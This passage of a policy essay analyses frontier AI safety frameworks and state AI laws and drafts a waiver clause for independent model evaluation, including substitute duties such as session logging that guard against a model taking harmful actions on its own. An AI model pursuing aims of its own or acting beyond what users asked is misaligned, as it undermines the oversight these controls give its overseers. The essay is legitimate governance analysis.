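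The new policy keeps some commitments that depend on competitors. They apply to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own safeguards match theirs |
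| Neither | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

This reverses the burden of proof. Under the old clause, Anthropic was bound unless a rival was careless. Now it is bound only if it has a clear lead or all its competitors are careful, so one careless competitor can release it from the second commitment. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. When the situation is unclear, Anthropic may now go ahead by default.

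The definition of "highly capable" therefore matters a great deal, and Anthropic revised it in April and again in July 2026. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. A company that controls the definition can avoid safeguards by changing it, much as American agencies can by relabelling a system.

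A Risk Report that relies on marginal risk needs the Trust's approval, but the board need only consult the Trust before amending the policy. The board could therefore remove the approval requirement without the Trust's consent.

Anthropic replaced its old promise with new duties to publish Risk Reports and safety goals. An outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, which can start up to a week after the board receives the report, so their criticism may come after the decision.

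### When a framework becomes law

Until January 2026, a company that broke its own framework mainly risked its reputation. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

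The law specifies which subjects a framework must cover but largely lets the developer choose how strict to be. A company might want to release a model after a week of outside testing when its framework requires a month.

| What the company does | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Releases the model and ignores the rule | Violation |
| Uses an exception written into its framework | Lawful if it meets its own conditions |
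| Changes the rule to one week, then releases the model | Lawful if it publishes the change and a justification in time |

An exception that a company wrote for itself can thus become lawful. The vaguer its conditions, the harder it is for the attorney general to prove that the company failed to meet them. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a promise they cannot keep may now lead to a penalty.

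The justification is a kind of certification, but the law sets no standard for it, and the company can publish it after the release. The attorney general can still act against materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company would be unwise to invent its reasons.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated their voluntary promises from their legal ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the new laws. This document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and has no competitor clause. Under it, OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level without further safeguards. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in separate documents.

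Because the two frameworks are separate, OpenAI could not defend a breach of its legal framework by citing a rival's actions, which makes that framework stricter than the voluntary one. But OpenAI could probably relax a voluntary safeguard without breaking SB 53, as long as it stayed within the legal framework. The legal framework leaves it considerable room, because OpenAI itself judges which risks are acceptable, based on the "totality of available evidence".

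A company that can interpret its own rules in its favour can avoid a requirement without using an exception clause. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its *Preparedness Framework* required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims of its own, if a model is High in any category. This requirement appears under the heading of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. OpenAI denied any violation, arguing that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that also had such autonomy. No public enforcement case seems to have followed, and none is known over any other framework under SB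 53.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows the California model and takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a company could not have escaped that ban by rewriting its framework. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, so New York, like California, will rely mainly on what developers promise.

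The European Union gives a company's own exceptions less weight than California does. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties on models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the code agrees to proceed with a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, and to send its framework and any updates to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act. It can examine whether a developer has reduced the risk enough to satisfy the Act, whatever exceptions the developer's framework allows, whereas California's attorney general is mostly limited to examining whether the developer did what it said it would do.

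## Drafting an override clause for an AI safety rule

The hypothetical AI rule requires an independent evaluation before a frontier model's release, but its simple waiver clause lets the director of the AI agency waive this requirement for 90 days at a time. If directors kept renewing the waiver, as presidents did with the requirement to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, a model could stay on the market for 20 years without an independent evaluation.

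A better clause would be fairly easy to use on the first day and harder to keep using. Most of its text would cover the developer's duties while the override is in effect and the other ways officials might bypass the evaluation.

### What the director signs

> The director may waive the evaluation of one named model, for named users and one named purpose, if that use is vital to national security. The director may not waive any other duty, and no waiver lets anyone publish a model's weights.

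The word "vital" comes from the simple clause and probably adds little, because officials have signed waivers with equally strict wording without apparent difficulty. Naming the model, the users and the purpose matters more, because judges enforce the scope of a waiver more readily than its legal standard.

> Before the waiver starts, the director personally signs a statement that sets out:
> - what has happened, and when;
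> - what the users need the model to do, and the trial in which it did so;
> - which evaluated models they tried first, and where those fell short;
> - which tests the evaluator has finished, with the results, and when it will finish the rest;
> - when each substitute duty began.
>
> The evaluator then has two days to comment in writing on these facts. The director sends the statement and the comment to the legislature.

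The list is a response to the Child Soldiers Prevention Act, under which one certification covered seven governments in a single sentence. There is fairly strong evidence that such a vague certification restrains nobody, but less evidence that a specific one does better. One model for the contents is the Leahy law, which bars American aid to foreign military and police units that have committed serious human rights abuses. The Pentagon's version has a waiver. According to FindLaw's *10 U.S.C. § 362*, the report on each waiver must describe the abuse, the extraordinary circumstances, the purpose and duration of the aid, and the units involved, so an official could hardly reuse it for another unit.

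The evaluator's comment is about a different failure, in which the people who want a waiver also judge the facts. NASA had this problem with the space shuttle. About 6,000 waivers of technical specifications were in place when Columbia broke up in 2003, according to the 2005 article *Backstop*, and the shuttle programme, which had a schedule to keep, was responsible for them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, was quoted as saying by Graham Warwick of Flight International. The board (2003) recommended that an independent engineering authority take charge of the requirements and "all waivers to them".

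A month before the next flight, only about 300 waivers remained. Some of the reduction was tidying up, so it is weaker evidence for an independent check than it looks. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* quotes a NASA manager as saying the agency had got rid of "clutter and out-of-date paperwork". It also reports that there were 1,672 accepted flaws in critical systems, the kind that could destroy a shuttle, when Columbia launched. The change in that number would be a better test of the independent check than the change in the total.

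The AI evaluator comments but has no veto, because it knows what the model did in tests but not how badly a power company needs help. The director must not be able to hire, pay or dismiss the evaluator. The State Department's inspector general lost his job while investigating the 2019 emergency arms sales. In a partisan report, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee minority (2026) counted more than 20 inspectors general whom President Trump had fired or forced out since January 2025.

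> A director who knowingly signs a false statement commits an offence. If the developer knowingly supplied the false fact, the waiver never protected the developer.

No official in the American cases seems to have faced such a penalty over a waiver, so it is unknown whether penalties would help. Prosecutors could at least use them here, because they could prove that nobody ran the trial the director described, whereas it would be hard to prove that a government's steps against child recruitment were not "effective". The offence covers only deliberate falsehood, because directors who feared prosecution for honest mistakes would refuse waivers they ought to grant. Prosecutors also work for the same government as the director, so the second sentence may do more good. A waiver makes a developer's release lawful, and the risk of losing that protection gives the developer a reason not to invent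 test results.

### Substitute duties

When an evaluator has not finished testing a model, it is safest to assume the model would have failed. The fallback obligations should therefore be the ones a regulator would want for a model known to be dangerous.

| Duty while the waiver lasts | Danger it reduces | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Only named users have access, through the developer's own servers | Misuse by the public, and copies nobody can recall | The agency keeps the list of users |
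| The developer logs every session, reviews suspicious ones daily and can cut off a user within an hour | Misuse by an approved user, or harmful actions by the model itself | The evaluator inspects a sample of logs |
| The developer protects the weights as strictly as those of a model that failed | Theft | An outside team tries to break in during the first week |
| The developer reports serious incidents within 24 hours | Harm nobody foresaw | The agency, evaluator and panel all receive the report |
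| The evaluator finishes the skipped evaluation by day 90 | Continued ignorance of what the model can do | The evaluator publishes the result |

Restricted access helps most against misuse. If one person in a million would use the model to cause serious harm, 50 million customers would include about 50 such people. With 200 users, the chance of even one is about 1 in 5,000, before any vetting. But restricted access does little against a foreign intelligence service that steals the weights, or a model that takes harmful actions no user asked for, so the table also includes security and monitoring.

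Good substitute duties also make more waivers worth granting. In the earlier example, a waiver did harm worth 70, so it was justified only in the 30% of cases where the benefit exceeded 70. If the duties cut the harm to 20, a waiver would be justified in 80% of cases. Drafters who get these duties right can therefore set a looser legal standard.

The evidence for fallback obligations is encouraging, but it comes from very few cases. The best example is the Grayrocks Dam, whose owners paid for crane habitat. Under the AI clause, the developer owes these obligations no matter who asked for the waiver, so it could not escape them as the Gulf drillers did. If the government asked for the waiver, it can pay the developer's costs by contract.

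The Leahy law has a weaker substitute duty. A government that receives American equipment may distribute it to units the State Department cannot identify in advance. Under a 2022 amendment, the government must agree in writing to keep such aid from any unit on a list of barred units. The department's inspector general counted 22 of these agreements, including those with Israel and Ukraine (State OIG 2024). But an agreement protects people only if the list is complete, and the department can leave a unit off by never reaching a decision about it. A substitute duty should not depend on a further decision by officials who may prefer not to make one, so the duties in the table start when the waiver does.

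### How long it lasts

> A waiver lasts up to 30 days. The director may renew it once, for up to 30 days, on a new statement showing what the model has achieved and why events since the last statement make more time necessary. From day 60, only the panel may renew it, and only for users who would otherwise suffer a specific harm. Those users must keep an evaluated replacement ready. If the evaluation finds a danger, the waiver ends after three days unless the panel decides that the substitute duties contain the danger. The waiver also ends on day 90 if the evaluation is unfinished, unless the evaluator caused the delay. No model may be under a waiver for more than 180 days in total. When a waiver ends, the users' access keys stop working.

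Short terms do not stop renewals by themselves. The embassy and Cuba waivers suggested this, and emergency orders for American power plants are a newer example. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order a power plant to stay available in an emergency. In May 2025 the department issued such an order for the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was due to close. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* counts the orders up to March 2026, for Campbell and other facilities. Most lasted 60 to 90 days, but according to POWER, the department renewed the Campbell order in August and November 2025 and continued to renew it after that. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) records another from 15 November 2026. If none lapsed in between, that was the seventh in a row.

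The department had real evidence of strain on the grid, since the regional operator issued alerts on at least 40 of 69 days in summer 2025. But the department also cited a forecast shortage of 1.4 gigawatts in 2027, growing to 8.2 by 2030, which seems a better reason for a new energy policy than for a 90-day emergency order. Michigan is among those challenging the orders in court. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand*, the state's attorney general argued that earlier orders delaying a plant's retirement had addressed only "concrete, particularized emergencies".

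The AI clause therefore requires something new at the first renewal and does not let the director grant the second. The panel is the weakest part of this design. In the United States, *Chadha* rules out using a committee of Congress, and a president might be able to dismiss the panel's members. But a waiver continues only with the panel's active consent, so it would end if the panel had no members.

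The absolute limit has the least evidence behind it, and the limit on TikTok's extension failed. The 180 days is a guess at how long a legislature would need to pass a special law to keep the model in use. The expiring keys should help, because they cut off access without government action. A developer that reissued them would be breaking the law.

### Other ways round the evaluation

> The same statement, substitute duties and time limits apply to any other decision that lets people use a frontier model before its evaluation is complete, and the agency lists the decision in the same public register. Such decisions include extensions, pilots, promises not to enforce the rule, and findings that the rule does not cover a model. If the agency has not decided within 30 days whether the rule covers a model, the rule covers it. A change to the evaluation rules does not apply to a model whose evaluation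 has begun. No other law removes these duties unless it names this section.

The evidence for this part is among the best, because officials have often found another route instead of using an override, as US agencies did when they relabelled their AI systems. The sentence about rule changes responds to Anthropic's narrowing of a security standard just before the company had to meet it.

In a register with 6,000 entries, like NASA's, the few that mattered would be hard to find. A register for an AI safety rule should therefore leave out models that are plainly too small for the rule, and include a finding of "not covered" only for a model above the size at which the rule normally applies.

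### An attack on the power grid

On 1 March (day 1), attackers shut down control systems at 12 power companies. The government's cyber-defence agency wants to use a new model that is four weeks into a 16-week evaluation. In a two-hour trial, the model finds how the attackers got into one company, which two evaluated models had failed to do. The director cannot wait for a full statement, so she signs a short one that covers only the attack and the trial. That evening, 200 named analysts start using the model, with every session logged.

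She completes the statement on 3 March. Two days later the evaluator confirms the test results but points out that one of the older models was tested without the tools the new one had. The director repeats the comparison, gets the same answer and corrects the statement.

On 30 March, day 30, the waiver expires at midnight unless the director renews it. The analysts have cleared eight companies, but the attackers have twice returned to systems that seemed clean. Their return is a new fact, and she renews the waiver for 30 days.

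On 29 April, day 60, the attackers are active at only four of the 12 companies. All 12 have got used to the model and would like to keep it for routine security work. Under the simple clause, the waiver would have lasted 90 days, and the director could then have signed it again. Instead, the panel has to decide, and it renews the waiver for the four companies and lets the other eight lose access.

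On 24 May the evaluator finishes and reports that the model can attack industrial systems with little human help. This is unsurprising, because the model was chosen for its skill at tracing such an attack. The panel decides that the danger is contained, since only 60 users still have access and every session is logged. The developer starts to fix the problem, and the evaluator prepares to retest the model.

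*27 August, day 180.* The new tests still have three weeks to run, but the keys stop working at midnight. The four companies switch to the evaluated model they have kept ready since April. If attackers are still in their systems, the companies could suffer serious harm in those three weeks, and in some emergencies the absolute limit would produce the wrong result. The legislature has had nearly six months to pass an exception. Without the limit, the override would end only if someone refused to renew it, which the embassy waivers suggest is unlikely.

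### If officials avoid the clause

A strict override clause may lead officials to rely on other exemptions that they don't have to report. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the Pentagon's use of the Leahy law in Afghanistan. The Secretary of Defense could waive the law in extraordinary circumstances but had to report the waiver to Congress within 15 days. Congress had also made the money for Afghan forces available "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and the Pentagon took this as permission to ignore the Leahy law without formal notice.

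*Child Sexual Assault in Afghanistan* (2017), a report by SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, found that the Pentagon relied on the "notwithstanding" words to keep aiding 12 units implicated in gross abuses in 2013 and eight more implicated in 2014. The Pentagon reported to Congress under the law's own exceptions for only three units, and a search of its records found no waivers. The Pentagon later said it knew of no other law it had used those words to avoid.

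The officials argued, perhaps with good reason, that cutting off one unit would expose American and NATO troops to attack, which might well have counted as an extraordinary circumstance. They also briefed some congressional staff, but they consistently preferred the route that didn't require a report. SIGAR suggested that Congress might want to forbid this use of the "notwithstanding" wording, and the last sentence of the coverage clause is meant to do so in advance. A later legislature could still override that sentence, but it would have to do so openly.

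Starting with a low burden also helps. Suppose that quietly ignoring the evaluation puts a burden of 60 on an official, while a waiver's burden is 20 on day 1, 50 on day 30 and 80 on day 60. The official will use the waiver first and be tempted to evade the rule only at day 60. By then the evaluator, the legislature and 12 power companies all know the model's name and the date its waiver expires, so quiet evasion should carry a higher burden than it would have on day 1. None of this would stop a president who was prepared to ignore the law openly.

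### Urgent and secret cases

> If delay would cause serious harm, the director may start the waiver after completing only the first two items of the statement. The waiver lapses after two days unless she completes the rest.

The short statement is modeled on the urgent routes in the EU's AI Act, but the decision still comes first and only the full paperwork comes later. Directors might use the short statement every time, as Secretaries of State have come to rely on emergency declarations for arms sales, but the two-day limit keeps the harm from that small. Emergencies can also leave more time than officials suggest, as in the 2019 arms sales.

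Some facts have to stay secret, such as how the government traced an attacker. The State Department's Leahy law has a reasonable compromise, which requires the department to publish the names of barred units as far as practicable. If publication would harm national security, the department must give the names to congressional committees in confidence with a written justification, as Human Rights First's *Transparency in the Leahy Laws* explains. Former officials told the group that the exception was meant to protect intelligence sources, not to spare other governments embarrassment. Even so, the department has published little.

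The AI clause should therefore say which facts can never be secret.

> The register always shows the model, the start and end dates, and the substitute duties in force. The director may put other facts in a secret annex for the evaluator, the panel and the responsible committees.

The evaluator needs staff with security clearances from the start, because getting them during an attack would take too long.

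### What to give up in a negotiation

Presidents may refuse to sign a law that restricts them, so the AI rule, like the Jerusalem Embassy Act, might not pass unless it gives the president broad discretion. Its supporters would then have to decide which parts to concede.

If supporters have to compromise, they should give up the legal standard first. Replacing "vital to national security" with "in the national interest" would look like a large concession but would probably change little, because strict wording has restrained few officials. They could next give up the offence of signing a false statement, since nobody knows whether it works. Losing the panel would be a real loss, but the 180-day limit could survive without it. Supporters should give up the substitute duties and the coverage clause last, because the duties reduce harm even if the director grants every waiver, and without the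 coverage clause officials could avoid the other provisions.

If the legislature insists on a clause with neither, the case for having no waiver becomes much stronger.

### The Leahy law and the case for no waiver

If a rule has no waiver, developers have nobody to lobby for one and officials have no certification to copy. The State Department's Leahy law comes close to having no waiver. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025), the Secretary of State cannot set the law aside in the national interest. Aid to a barred unit can resume only if the Secretary reports that its government is taking "effective steps" to bring those responsible for the abuse to justice. The evidence for barring a unit only has to support a reasonable belief that the abuse happened.

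The system seems to work in everyday cases, where leaving one police officer off a training course does an embassy little harm. *Improving Implementation of the Department of Defense Leahy Law* (McNerney, Blank and colleagues, 2017) reports that officials vetted about 180,000 people a year for both departments. From 2011 to 2015 they approved almost 90% of cases, rejected 0.3%, and suspended or cancelled about 9%. They usually suspended a case because they could not agree whether damaging information was credible, and cancelled one because paperwork was missing. The low rejection rate may mean that few candidates had bad records, or that doubtful cases ended in suspension instead.

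The system has worked much less well when applying the law would upset an important ally. *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers* (McBrien, 2026) describes an inspector general's finding that the State Department had a backlog of more than 12 years in reviewing allegations against Israeli units. Eleven senators complained in a letter that Israel's cases go through a slower process with more senior officials (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2025). According to Israel National News, a single objection can halt aid in ordinary vetting, whereas Israel's process works by consensus.

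Even a recommendation from that process did not force a decision. *Blinken Hasn't Acted on Staff Recommendations to Sanction Israeli Military Units*, a ProPublica report reprinted by Truthout, says that Secretary of State Antony Blinken left the panel's advice unanswered. Charles Blaha, who used to work on Leahy vetting at the department, calls the practice unlawful in *Inspector General Report Shows State Department's Unlawful "Israel Exception"* (2026).

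The executive branch does not apply the Leahy law to weapons that foreign governments buy with their own money. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2023) says its assistance also needs no Leahy vetting because the money comes from a different source.

A waiver might have forced the Secretary to name the Israeli units and defend the aid in writing. It might also have become routine, as it did under the Child Soldiers Prevention Act, and a Secretary willing to apply the ban still can. The record does not show which would have been better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leahy Laws Bar Military Aid to Human Rights Violators* quotes the Congressional Research Service as noting a "lack of systematic study of Leahy law results".

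The AI rule would avoid one of the Leahy law's main weaknesses, which is that aid continues if the Secretary of State does nothing. The AI rule bans release until the evaluator finishes, so the ban would stay in force if the director did nothing. A version without a waiver could therefore hold up better than the Leahy law, at least until a real emergency tempted the government to ignore it.

The clause can also allow waivers for some duties and not others. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and it is hard to think of an emergency that would require it, so the clause allows no waiver for that. A government might badly need to lend an unfinished model to 200 analysts, and doing so can mostly be undone.

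### When a company writes the clause

A company that adopts this clause for its own safety framework would both grant the waiver and benefit from it. NASA's shuttle programme was in the same position, except that a company can also rewrite the requirement. A certification from the chief executive to the company's own board would add little, so several parts of the clause have to change.

The request for an override should come from outside the company. A government agency, for example, could state in writing which emergency it faces and why it needs the model. Without such a request, a company could too easily treat a rival's product launch as an emergency. The evaluator's comment should go straight to the public or a regulator, and people whose pay does not depend on the release should make the final decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could make that decision, provided the board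 could not remove the Trust's role without the Trust's consent.

The substitute duties also need to set a fixed level of protection, such as limiting access to named users, that applies whatever competitors do. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival sets no fixed level, because what it requires depends on the rival's safeguards.

Amending a rule is the easiest way for a company to escape it, so the framework should apply any weaker rule only to models whose training starts after the company publishes the change. The company could amend that promise too, but it could make the promise harder to break by putting the clause in the framework it files under California's SB 53, where ignoring it could lead to a penalty, or in a contract with the evaluator. Few companies would do either voluntarily while their rivals promised less, which is a good reason to put the clause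 in a statute.
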